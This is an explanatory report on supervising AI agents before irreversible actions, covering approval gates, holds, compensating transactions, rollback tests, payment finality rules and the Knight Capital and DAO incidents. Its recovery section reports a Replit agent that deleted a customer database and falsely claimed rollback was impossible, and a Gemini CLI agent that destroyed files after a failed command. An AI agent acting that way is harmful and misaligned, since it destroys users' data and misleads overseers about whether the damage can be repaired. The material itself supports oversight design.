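An approval gate makes the process wait for a supervisor's decision. The time to harm, H, starts only when the action does, so if a foreman must approve a cutting list before any planks are cut, he can have lunch before reading it and the planks stay whole. This works only if the gate treats no response as a refusal. If it opens by itself after ten minutes, a foreman who takes longer than that may be too late to prevent the harm.

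Waiting for approval must also be harmless. If the kiln is too hot and the agent asks permission to turn it down, the timber may crack before anyone answers. The foreman should require approval for raising the temperature above a certain point, but never for lowering it to a safe level.

Gates fail when they produce too many requests. People who have approved hundreds of harmless actions tend to stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose the saw needed permission for each of 400 planks a day. At 30 seconds each, the foreman would spend three hours and 20 minutes on requests that were nearly all correct. If he came to read only one request in ten, he would miss nine errors in ten, although the log would list every plank as approved. Reviewing eight cutting lists a day instead, at five minutes each, would take 40 minutes and give him a better chance of noticing a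 mistake. Even selective rules can produce too many requests, as they did in Waghmare and Sufi's replay.

A careful supervisor can still lack the evidence to judge a request. "Cut 50 planks to 1,180 mm" looks reasonable to a foreman who can't see that the customer ordered 1,810 mm. The agent's request should show the original order beside the proposed cut. A summary is a poor substitute, because an agent that misread the order will probably repeat the mistake when summarizing it.

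### An experiment on intervening before irreversible actions

A gate also depends on the supervisor recognising a mistake and knowing what to do instead. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) tested this with only AI models as supervisors, so the results do not show how well a person would do.

The agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulation of an online shop's back office. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, the supervisor saw the work so far and the action the agent was about to take. It could allow the action or replace it with another. Each supervisor could intervene only once in a run and did not know whether the run would fail.

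Canale and Soulis used 87 recorded runs, 62 failed and 25 successful. After an intervention, they restored the simulation to the moment before the agent's action, carried out the replacement action and let the same agent continue. They did this five times, and five more times with the original action, because the agent might have recovered without help. If the agent succeeded four times out of five with the replacement and once with its own action, for example, the intervention scored 60 points. For the net score, they averaged over all 87 runs and subtracted five points for each intervention.

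| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Gain on failing runs (points) | Successful runs interrupted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

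The supervisors interrupted almost every failing run, but their interventions raised the success rate on those runs by less than half. Stopping a failing run is therefore much easier than fixing it. An approval gate that can only permit or refuse an action would prevent the harmful action but leave the task unfinished.

Four of the models also diagnosed the same 62 failures afterwards, when they could see the whole run and knew that it had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points at diagnosis and 30.6 as a live supervisor. When supervising live, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or look up an order, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterwards. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two roles. An organisation should therefore test a supervisor on live interventions, because a model that explains past failures well may not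 prevent new ones.

The false alarms did almost no harm in the simulation, but they could matter more where failures are rarer. Over 70% of the simulated runs were heading for failure, far more than most organisations would accept. If only one run in a hundred failed and a supervisor interrupted 12% of the successful ones, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did, it would interrupt about 12 successful runs for every failing one. The 12% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 25 runs.

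Canale and Soulis selected failures that the agents repeated, and most of these came from one small model. The simulation also waited as long as the supervisor needed. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of R and no evidence about fatigue. A run had 17 irreversible actions on average, so a person who spent two minutes on each would need 34 minutes per run.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

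Even perfect judgement of single actions can miss harm that comes from many actions together. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. The leader might have approved every refusal, even though she would never have wanted this overall result.

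Baum and colleagues argue that people should do more of their supervision before the agent starts. In Sheridan's terms, they would put more effort into planning and teaching beforehand and into learning afterwards, because constant monitoring defeats the purpose of delegating the work. The leader would write what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- The purposes of the work, such as keeping her calendar manageable while protecting time for students.
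- The limits of the agent's authority, such as a ban on forwarding unpublished manuscripts.
- The considerations that should guide unclear cases, such as the priority of students over journalists.
- The conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her.

After the agent has worked for a while, the supervisor reviews the pattern of its actions and revises the agenda. This requires an agenda that includes reasons as well as rules, records she can realistically read, and software that applies her revisions promptly. The agenda supplements live supervision, because its conditions for handing back a decision determine when she has to step in.

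Those conditions can also supply a limit that the task lacked. If the agent must ask after declining three students in a week, a simple counter can detect a pattern that no single refusal reveals. But somebody has to think of counting refusals, and Baum and colleagues expect the leader to discover some of her limits only by inspecting what the agent has done. That is soon enough if she can still offer the students another meeting, but too late if a manuscript has already leaked.

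Baum and colleagues consider the objection that their approach gives only an illusion of control. An organisation could write an agenda, keep records and hold reviews without changing anything the agent does. They accept that they cannot rule this out, but reply that their approach makes the illusion easier to identify, because an agenda that gives reasons differs from a checklist and inspecting patterns differs from merely keeping records. The leader also remains answerable for harm within her role, whether or not she completed the paperwork. By "answerable" they mean that she owes the people affected an explanation, even if she is not to blame.

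This reply is convincing about responsibility but less so about prevention. Owing a student an explanation may motivate the leader to take precautions, but it does not give her more time to stop an error. The argument is also philosophical, and Baum and colleagues offer no experiment showing that an agenda reduces harm. They do accept the demanding consequence that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if current technology cannot meet their requirements for it.

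### What rules and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system in a safe state. Many AI agents fall outside the article because the Act does not class them as high-risk.

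Article 14 does not yet apply. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reviewed the drafts of the detailed standards in April 2026. They found that the standards were unfinished and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

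Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14's remedies will work for agents. For an automatic shutdown, somebody must specify the triggering events in advance, which is often impossible if the agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback requires a safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

The first part of the argument applies mainly to automatic switches, because a person can press a stop button without having foreseen the event. The person still needs enough time to notice the event and act. Article 14 sets no response time, so a provider could supply a working button that nobody can press before the harm occurs. Stops and rollbacks can still work well for actions that meet the relevant conditions, which is a reason to assess each kind of action separately.

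Gardhouse and colleagues find a further gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. Providers must build oversight measures into a system or specify them for the organisations that use it. Those organisations must assign competent people to oversee the system, but the Act does not clearly require them to implement complex oversight measures. A workshop could therefore receive a system with a well-designed approval gate but have nobody available to review its requests.

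Guidance that followed an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 is closer to the decision table. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. They can approve actions, monitor them live or review many at once. The guidance also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

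That last recommendation needs care where errors are irreversible. Suppose a foreman has approved 300 actions in a row and found no mistake. An agent that averages one mistake per hundred actions would still produce such a record about one time in 20. The record also doesn't show how long a mistake would take to cause harm, or whether anyone could undo it.

### When to assess the action again

The right kind of supervision can change even if the action stays the same. Four changes in particular call for a fresh assessment.

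| Change | What to estimate again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A faster model | H for harm that accumulates, and the time needed for reviews | The saw receives cutting lists twice as fast, so it reaches $300 of wasted timber in half the time. |
| A new tool | H and U for every action the tool allows | The agent gains control of a varnishing machine, and nobody can easily remove varnish once it has dried. |
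| Wider permissions | The worst case | The agent may heat four kilns instead of one, so a single error can ruin four loads. |
| Fewer staff | D and R | The workshop stops opening on Saturdays, so an alarm on Friday night waits until Monday. |

An agent's behaviour can also drift without anyone deciding to change it, for example when it stores new information in its memory. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. It is also unclear how much an agent may adapt before the law treats it as substantially modified. A foreman who reassesses the agent only after planned changes would miss drift, so he should also repeat his tests at fixed intervals, such as every three months.

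## Adding delay and means of recovery

If an action fails both parts of the condition, an organisation can prohibit it or change the process so that the harm comes later or can be repaired. Suppose a printing works uses an AI agent to send customers' catalogues to the presses. A press starts one minute after the agent's command, and printing can't be undone. If the agent picks an outdated file, H is one minute, but the production manager needs 25 minutes to learn of the error and cancel the job (D + R). If every job first waits an hour in a queue, H rises to 61 minutes and she can cancel the job in time.

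The hour in the queue is a hold. The table compares it with six other methods.

| Method | What it changes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: the action takes effect after a set time unless someone cancels it. | Adds the length of the hold to H. | Nobody looks during the hold, or circumstances change before it ends. |
| Limit on the rate or total of actions | Lengthens H when harm accumulates, and leaves less to reverse. | One action is enough to do the damage, or each copy of the agent has its own limit. |
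| Staged release: the action affects a small part first. | Lengthens H for everything outside the first stage. | The fault doesn't show in the first stage, or the next stage starts before D + R has passed. |
| Draft: the agent writes and a person sends. | H starts only when the person sends. | The person sends without reading, or outsiders can already see the draft. |
| Soft deletion: the system hides an item and erases it later. | Lengthens U until the item is erased. | The agent can erase hidden items too, or nobody misses the item in time. |
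| Snapshot stored out of the agent's reach | Lengthens U for as long as the snapshot exists. | The snapshot is old or incomplete, or restoring it erases later work. |
| Prepared compensating action, such as a cancellation | Shortens R for the repair. | The compensation fails, costs too much or comes after its deadline. |

A hold resembles an approval gate, except that the action goes ahead if nobody responds. The supervisor therefore needs to see some sign of the error before the hold ends. If the printing works learns of wrong catalogues only when customers complain a week later, an hour's hold is too short to help. The works could shorten D to minutes by sending each customer a picture of the first page when the hold begins. Longer holds give people time to organise a response, as in 2016, when a built-in wait of several weeks kept a thief from withdrawing cryptocurrency taken from The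 DAO, an investment fund.

An action that was right when the hold began may be wrong when it ends. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, describe an agent that finds a dataset has passed its checks and is ready for use. Using the data becomes unsafe if it later fails a check, but remains safe if somebody only updates its audit record. A program that cancels the action after any change would stop it in both cases. A better program would recheck the particular facts that made the action right.

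Staged releases limit the damage from errors that show quickly. CrowdStrike, a security company, extended staged release to more of its updates after a faulty one disabled millions of computers in 2024. If a printing company prints 200 copies of a 50,000-copy catalogue and checks them before continuing, an outdated file wastes only 200 copies, but the check would miss ink that fades after a month.

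An agent that writes drafts must be able to tell whether anyone has sent them. Otherwise it may carry on as if the recipient had read the message and agreed. Chen and colleagues point out that once a message has been sent, the only remaining options are an audit or compensation.

### Keeping recovery separate from the agent

An agent may be unable to repair its own errors. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It then moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the change, it looked for the files in the missing folder.

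In another case Vanlightly describes, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database and wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. The customer tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. A supervisor should therefore not rely on the agent to say whether an action can be undone.

Vanlightly recommends backups that the agent can read but not change, and a journal that records each operation before it happens. The journal helps a person work out what to reverse, even when the agent's account of what it did is wrong.

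### Compensating transactions

Databases group changes into transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all. A long transaction can delay shorter ones because it ties up the records it uses. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. If the series cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps it has completed.

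*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car. The table adds illustrative prices and a final email to the traveller.

| Step | Result | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book a flight for $600 | Succeeds | Cancel the flight | Nothing |
| 2. Book a hotel for $400 | Succeeds | Cancel the hotel | A $40 fee |
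| 3. Book a car | Fails | Not needed | Nothing |
| 4. Email a confirmation | Not started | Impossible once the traveller has read it | Not applicable |

The system cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if the agent had booked an airport transfer under the flight number, it might need that number to cancel the transfer. The whole trip is cancelled, and the traveller owes $40.

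Changing the order of the steps would have avoided the fee. If the agent had tried to book the car first, it would have failed before spending anything. Steps that often fail should come early if they are cheap to cancel, and irreversible steps such as the email should come last.

Others can see and act on a saga's steps before the whole saga finishes. While the agent held the hotel room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the booking does not compensate that guest. Recovery is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

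In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) applied sagas to language model agents. Such agents can forget earlier steps in a long conversation, so they may leave a hotel booking in place after a flight is cancelled. SagaLLM pairs each operation with a compensation and records which operations depend on which, so it can work out what to reverse.

People also need to know which steps will remain after a rollback. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a screen that previews a rollback and marks the effects the system can't compensate for automatically.

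### How well rollback has worked for AI agents

Most tests of recovery introduce a technical fault and check what the agent or the surrounding software leaves behind. They are weaker evidence about recovery from errors of judgement, where no tool reports a failure.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested whether different methods could keep invalid messages from going out. Each trial included a problem that should have stopped the message, such as a failed tool or outdated information. They ran 100 trials for each of five such problems.

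| Method | Invalid messages that went out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Return to a saved checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix, which holds messages until the whole task can be completed | 0 |
| Atomix with messages wrongly classified | 300 |

Compensation could not recall a sent message, and replaying from a checkpoint sometimes sent it again. Every method delivered all 500 valid messages. Like Atomix, two other methods that held messages let no invalid ones out, so the result comes from holding messages rather than from Atomix in particular. The last row shows that a hold works only if somebody has classified the action correctly.

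Atomix had less of an advantage for recovery in general. When Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail 30% of the time in a simulated shop, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay finished 16. The other methods finished at most two.

Perera and colleagues tested a program that records an agent's tool calls and runs the compensations itself. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the right result was to cancel the other two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, their program succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and an ordinary agent in none. With OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.4, every method failed in all three runs.

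Three runs are too few to rank the methods. Three of the four authors work for WSO2, a software company, and the team had to repair SagaLLM's code before testing it. But the failures with GPT-5.4 are a reason not to assume that a better model will recover better. The team's program treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensation for it. This default is dangerous because a tool with no compensation may be irreversible, so it would be safer to require approval before using one.

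A lost reply causes a different problem, because an agent that never receives confirmation of a successful charge may charge the customer again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 tasks. Two small open models succeeded in 83.5% of trials without a fault. When they repeated those successful trials with a lost reply, they succeeded in only 46.7% of them. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, had a success rate of only about 21% when they simply retried.

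When every service could recognise and ignore a repeated request, the commercial models' success rate rose to 97.2%. A compensating action needs the same protection, because a repeated refund pays the customer twice. Sah and colleagues did not test sagas, snapshots, or faults that occur during compensation.

*Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Even the most capable models, with explicit recovery strategies, could not recover completely. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) had better results with a narrower form of recovery, in which software restored the conversation and tools to the start of an interrupted turn. After tool failures late in a task, agents using two versions of this rollback completed 27 and 29 of 30 goals.

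### Whether a hold is worth its cost

Holding an action is worthwhile if the delay costs less than the loss it prevents on average:

value of a hold per action = chance of error × share of errors caught × loss avoided

If 0.1% of the printing works' jobs are wrong, people catch 60% of the wrong ones during the hold, and each catch avoids a loss of $50,000, the hold is worth

0.001 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $30 per job

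The cost to compare with this $30 includes late deliveries, staff time and any correct jobs that people cancel by mistake.

The same calculation helps choose the length of the hold. If the works would catch 20% of wrong jobs with a ten-minute hold, 60% with a one-hour hold and 66% with a four-hour hold, the holds are worth $10, $30 and $33 per job. Extending the hold from one hour to four adds only $3, which is worthwhile only if the three extra hours cost less than $3 per job.

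Good means of recovery reduce the value of a hold. If customers would accept a $5,000 correction slip instead of a reprint, catching the error saves only $5,000, and the one-hour hold is worth $3.

The chance of error is often the least certain figure. If 1% of the jobs were wrong, the one-hour hold would be worth $300 instead of $30. The formula also assumes that the organisation can absorb an occasional loss. It is a poor guide if one error could bankrupt the company or kill someone.

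### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studied a similar problem in environmental policy. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry showed that waiting before an irreversible decision can have a value of its own. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying the commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

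Suppose a town is deciding whether to drain a marsh for farmland. Draining it would gain the town $10 million if the marsh is ordinary, but lose $8 million if the marsh protects the town from floods. The two cases are equally likely, so draining it now gains $1 million on average. A study will settle the question in a year, and waiting for it costs $2 million.

With the study's result, the town would drain the marsh only if it turned out to be ordinary, and would gain $5 million on average before the cost of waiting. Without the result, it would expect to gain only $1 million. The difference, $4 million, is the quasi-option value. It exceeds the $2 million cost of waiting, so the town should wait even though draining now looks profitable.

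If nobody carries out the study, the town will know no more in a year than it does today. The quasi-option value is then zero, and the town pays $2 million for nothing. Likewise, a hold on an AI agent's action is worth nothing if nobody will look at the action and nothing else will reveal an error, because the share of errors caught in the formula for a hold is zero.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. Sometimes people can learn only by acting, and then a staged release is more useful than a hold. For example, a print shop won't find out that a new ink smears on glossy paper until it prints a first batch of, say, 200 copies, however long the job waits in the queue.

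### When delay does harm

An obvious objection to holds is that waiting can itself do harm. If an agent detects a burst pipe, an hour's hold before it closes the valve will flood the building. If attackers are already exploiting a software flaw, every hour without the patch gives them more time to attack. A supplier's offer may expire during the hold, or a rival may accept it first.

The cost test can include harm caused by the delay itself. Suppose holding a security patch for an hour is worth $30 because it may reveal a fault in the patch. If that hour also raises the chance of a $200,000 break-in by 0.05 percentage points, the delay has an expected cost of $100, so the organisation should install the patch at once or try it briefly on a few computers first.

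The objection rules out using the same hold for every action, but holds can vary. The agent could close the water valve immediately and wait an hour before reopening it. An organisation can also let holds be lifted in an emergency but require a second person to do it, so that someone who is pressured or deceived can't lift one alone.

The person who can lift a hold has to be available before the delay does serious harm. They may also start to lift holds out of habit, especially if the agent describes every request as urgent. The organisation should therefore record the reason each time a hold is lifted and check later whether the emergency was real.

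This reply works less well in fast markets. If rivals respond within a second, a hold long enough for a person to act will lose the deal. The company can still limit the size of each deal and the daily total, so that an error costs no more than the company can tolerate. A hold that applied to every competitor would put none at a disadvantage, but a single company can't impose one.

### Testing recovery

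A supervisor can't usually judge a product's means of recovery from its documentation. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and related safeguards. Of these, 40 clearly described how agents used tools, but only two clearly described recovery. They did not count simply retrying a task as recovery. Their sample was not representative, one person did most of the coding of the documents, and some systems may have undisclosed safeguards.

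An undo command may also do nothing. When Waghmare and Sufi used a tool to update a database, the tool committed each change before returning a result, so the database's rollback command had nothing to reverse. They could restore the old values only because they had saved them separately.

Staff can find such problems and measure R with a restoration drill. The drill is like a rehearsal for estimating H, except that staff time the whole recovery, including the search for the right backup and the final check. Suppose the printing works has to restore its list of jobs within three hours of an error, before the night shift uses it, and D is 25 minutes. The manager expects the restoration to take half an hour. In a Sunday drill, staff need 50 minutes to reach the only employee with the password, 80 minutes to load the snapshot and 30 minutes to check it. D + R is three hours and five minutes,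 so they would miss the deadline. If a colleague on duty also had the password and could start within five minutes, D + R would be two hours and 20 minutes.

Loading a small test file would have hidden the 80 minutes, so a drill should use a realistic amount of data. It should also include an interruption halfway through and work entered after the snapshot, to show whether the restoration erases that work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that rollback should be a tested procedure and lists other things staff may have to restore, such as the agent's earlier settings, memory and tool versions.

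To test a hold, the organisation needs to record how often it led to a cancellation, whether the cancelled action was wrong, and which errors were found only afterwards. Suppose the works held 20,000 jobs in a year and cancelled 16, of which 12 were wrong and four were correct, while another eight wrong jobs went through. The error rate was 20 in 20,000, or 0.1%, and the hold caught 12 of the 20 errors, or 60%. At $50,000 per error, the hold saved $600,000, or $30 per job, which matches the formula.

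A year without cancellations could mean that the agent made no errors or that nobody checked its actions. The works can find out which by planting errors, as the furniture shop did with its dispatcher.

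## Payments, trades and other transactions

Suppose a brewery uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and sends the money from the brewery's bank account. It makes about 40 payments a day, averaging €2,000. The finance manager supervises it alongside other work. She usually responds to a notification within 20 minutes, but one time in a hundred she takes three hours or more.

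The agent could pay an invoice twice, pay the wrong amount, or send money to a criminal posing as a supplier with new bank details. An honest supplier who receives €2,000 too much will normally return it or deduct it from the next invoice, but a criminal will not, so the undo window depends on who receives the money as well as how the brewery sends it.

### When a payment becomes final

A payment is final when the payer can no longer take it back without the recipient's agreement. The table compares four ways of paying, using EU rules for the bank transfers.

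| Method | Time until the recipient has the money | Who can reverse it | Until when | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Seconds to approve, usually a few days to reach the seller | The seller, or the payer's bank through a chargeback | Often 120 days for a chargeback under Visa and Mastercard rules | Time spent gathering evidence, and the seller may contest the claim |
| Batch bank transfer | Usually the next business day | The payer, if the payment has a later date; afterwards the recipient | The end of the business day before the agreed date | Little before the deadline; afterwards the bank may charge for trying to recover the money |
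| Instant bank transfer | 10 seconds | The recipient | No fixed deadline, but a criminal may move the money at once | The same as for a late batch reversal |
| Blockchain transfer | Minutes to about an hour, depending on the network | The recipient | No fixed deadline | A network fee, if the recipient agrees |

Cards protect the payer the longest, but a chargeback needs a recognised ground, such as goods that never arrived. If the agent orders the wrong malt and an honest seller delivers it, the brewery may have no ground for a chargeback.

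The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the recipient's bank to make the money from an instant payment available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. If the payer's bank receives no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account. This requirement does not cover mistaken payments that go through.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant transfers, and may not charge more for these than for ordinary transfers. Banks may make instant transfers the default. They must also accept instant payments in packages, and the ten-second limit for each payment starts when the bank separates it from the package. If a brewery's nightly batch becomes a package of instant payments, the brewery loses the time it had to cancel them.

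Because H is ten seconds, the finance manager cannot prevent a wrong instant payment by responding to an alarm. Banks had a similar problem with sanctions. They compared the payer and payee of each transfer with lists of people whose assets governments had frozen. Most matches were false, but staff could not check them within the time limit, so banks rejected the payments. Under the regulation, banks instead check their own customers at least once a day, before anyone tries to pay.

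Two other protections in the regulation apply before a payment is made. Before the payer authorises a transfer, the payer's bank must check the recipient's name against the account number and warn the payer if they do not match. If they almost match, the bank must show the name that belongs to the account. Businesses that send payments in batches can opt out of this check, but a brewery with a payment agent should keep it and make the agent stop at every warning. The payer can also set a maximum amount per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse any payment that exceeds it. Since the payer can change this limit at any time before placing a payment order, the agent should not have permission to change it.

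### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A firm that trades shares has even less time to catch errors than one that pays invoices, because trading errors can accumulate within seconds. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the best-known case. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere and did not retest the function. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had activated it. On any server without the new code, that setting would start Power Peg, which no longer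 stopped when an order was complete.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From July 27, 2012 | Knight installs the new code over several days. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks the work. |
| August 1, 8:01 am | Knight's systems begin emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". They send 97 such emails before the market opens. |
| 9:30 am | The market opens. The eighth server starts sending unwanted orders, and senior staff see large positions building up. |
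| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause. They remove the new code from the other seven servers, which activates Power Peg there too. |
| About 10:15 am | Knight stops the orders. |

Knight had released the code in stages, but this did not reveal the fault because the trading programme that used the new setting did not begin until August 1. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

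H ran from the faulty installation to 9:30 on August 1. The split between D and R depends on whether the emails count as the first sign of the fault. If they do, D ended at 8:01, 89 minutes before any harm, and R was about two hours and 14 minutes because nobody used the emails to find the fault. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If the emails do not count, D ended when staff saw the positions at 9:30, and R was about 45 minutes. Assigning someone to read the emails could have prevented the whole loss, whereas a faster response after 9:30 could only have reduced it.

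The loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would still have cost about $51 million. The actual rate probably varied, because the loss depended on later prices and the attempted fix made seven more servers faulty.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained positions, but no program enforced it. By the end, Knight had unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. These positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate they would have passed the limit in less than a second, so only an automatic cutoff could have acted in time. Staff had to watch the monitoring screen themselves, and it did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

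Knight's staff also tried to repair the router before they stopped it. They needed a correct diagnosis to repair it, but could have disconnected it knowing only that something was badly wrong. The SEC found that Knight lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight also lacked a simple program to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after trading began on Monday. Knight corrected the procedures that had caused that error but did not review its protection against faulty orders in general. The case is also a reason to check, after a recovery drill, that nothing from the drill is still in use.

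### The DAO's waiting period

A built-in waiting period gave people four weeks to respond to a theft from The DAO that took only hours. The DAO was a fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain network, and had raised more than $150 million in May 2016. On June 17 an attacker found that the function for leaving the fund could call itself repeatedly and pay out each time. WithSecure Labs (2016), a security research group, put the theft at 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $53 million. The developers had known of the flaw since June 12 but had not fixed it.

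In the 2016 attack on Ethereum's DAO, the attacker moved ether into a "child DAO", a new fund that investors had to create to leave the original one. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days. SiliconANGLE (2016) described the wait as part of a precaution against rapid withdrawals, but the wait also restricted honest investors. In Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), a computer scientist who had warned about the fund recalls that the inability to withdraw directly was the first danger sign he noticed.

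Buterin proposed changing Ethereum's software to freeze the stolen ether without reversing any transaction. According to Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum soft fork DoS vector* (2016), the freeze had strong support and would have started on June 30, but it had a flaw that exposed the network to attack. Meanwhile, volunteers used the attacker's method to move the fund's remaining ether to safety.

That left the more controversial option of moving the stolen ether back to the investors. Opponents argued that the investors had accepted the program's code as their agreement, and that if the network changed one result, it could change others. Fortune's *Blockchain VC fund hacked* (2016) reported an open letter, purportedly from the attacker, which said the attacker had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code. Supporters of a reversal replied that investors had not agreed to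 lose their money just because the code contained a mistake. The theft also mattered to the whole network because the attacker held 5% of all ether.

On July 15 the Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) announced a vote on whether its main software should adopt the reversal by default, and warned that little time remained. The reversal took effect on July 20, 33 days after the theft. The 27 days had passed by then, but they set only the earliest date the attacker could start withdrawing the ether. Investors got their money back. Some participants rejected the change and kept the original record, which became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

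The opponents were therefore right that a reversal would have a lasting drawback, though it did restore the investors' money. It was possible only because much of a network agreed to change its software. No network will do this for a brewery that pays the wrong invoice, so the brewery should treat a blockchain transfer as irreversible. A small payer can learn more from Buterin's advice at the time, which was that developers should limit the amount at risk in such a program to about $10 million until they had better ways to find bugs.

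### Delaying suspicious payments

Since October 30, 2024, British law has let banks and other payment firms delay a payment when they suspect fraud. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the rule.

A firm may delay a payment only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. An unusual payment is not enough, because many customers make unusual payments for good reasons. The firm can then wait until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, but only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the recipient's bank. Once it establishes that it should make the payment, it must do so immediately.

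The firm must normally tell the payer by the end of the next business day about the delay, the reason and any information it needs. It must also cover interest and charges the delay causes, such as a supplier's late fee, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

This delay would only partly protect a British brewery. The bank has to notice the fraud before it sends the money, and it may have only seconds to do so if the payment is instant. The rule does not apply if the agent mistakenly pays a supplier twice, because nobody has been dishonest. It also excludes payments abroad and card payments that the seller initiates. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the rule will not apply, so the finance manager should check the contract.

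Nobody has yet measured how much fraud the delay rule prevents. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied scams in which criminals trick people into authorising a payment. It covered a separate rule, in force from October 2024, that requires payment firms to reimburse many victims, and treated the delay rule only as background. Six of the 12 firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary reimbursement code reported introducing or changing payment delays since 2023, as did two of the 11 that had joined. These counts are approximate because Frontier Economics derived them from free-text answers.

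Losses from such scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, according to the accompanying presentation, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026). It identifies the reimbursement rule as a key reason for the fall. Some of the fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover, since losses from scams involving them rose by £39 million a year.

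One firm began holding payments that its fraud controls had flagged and releasing them after an investigation. Its losses were about half what it had forecast, but it had also introduced new detection models and warnings, so the difference cannot be attributed to the holds alone. Firms worried most about delays for business customers, who might be unable to pay staff or suppliers on time. The financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays.

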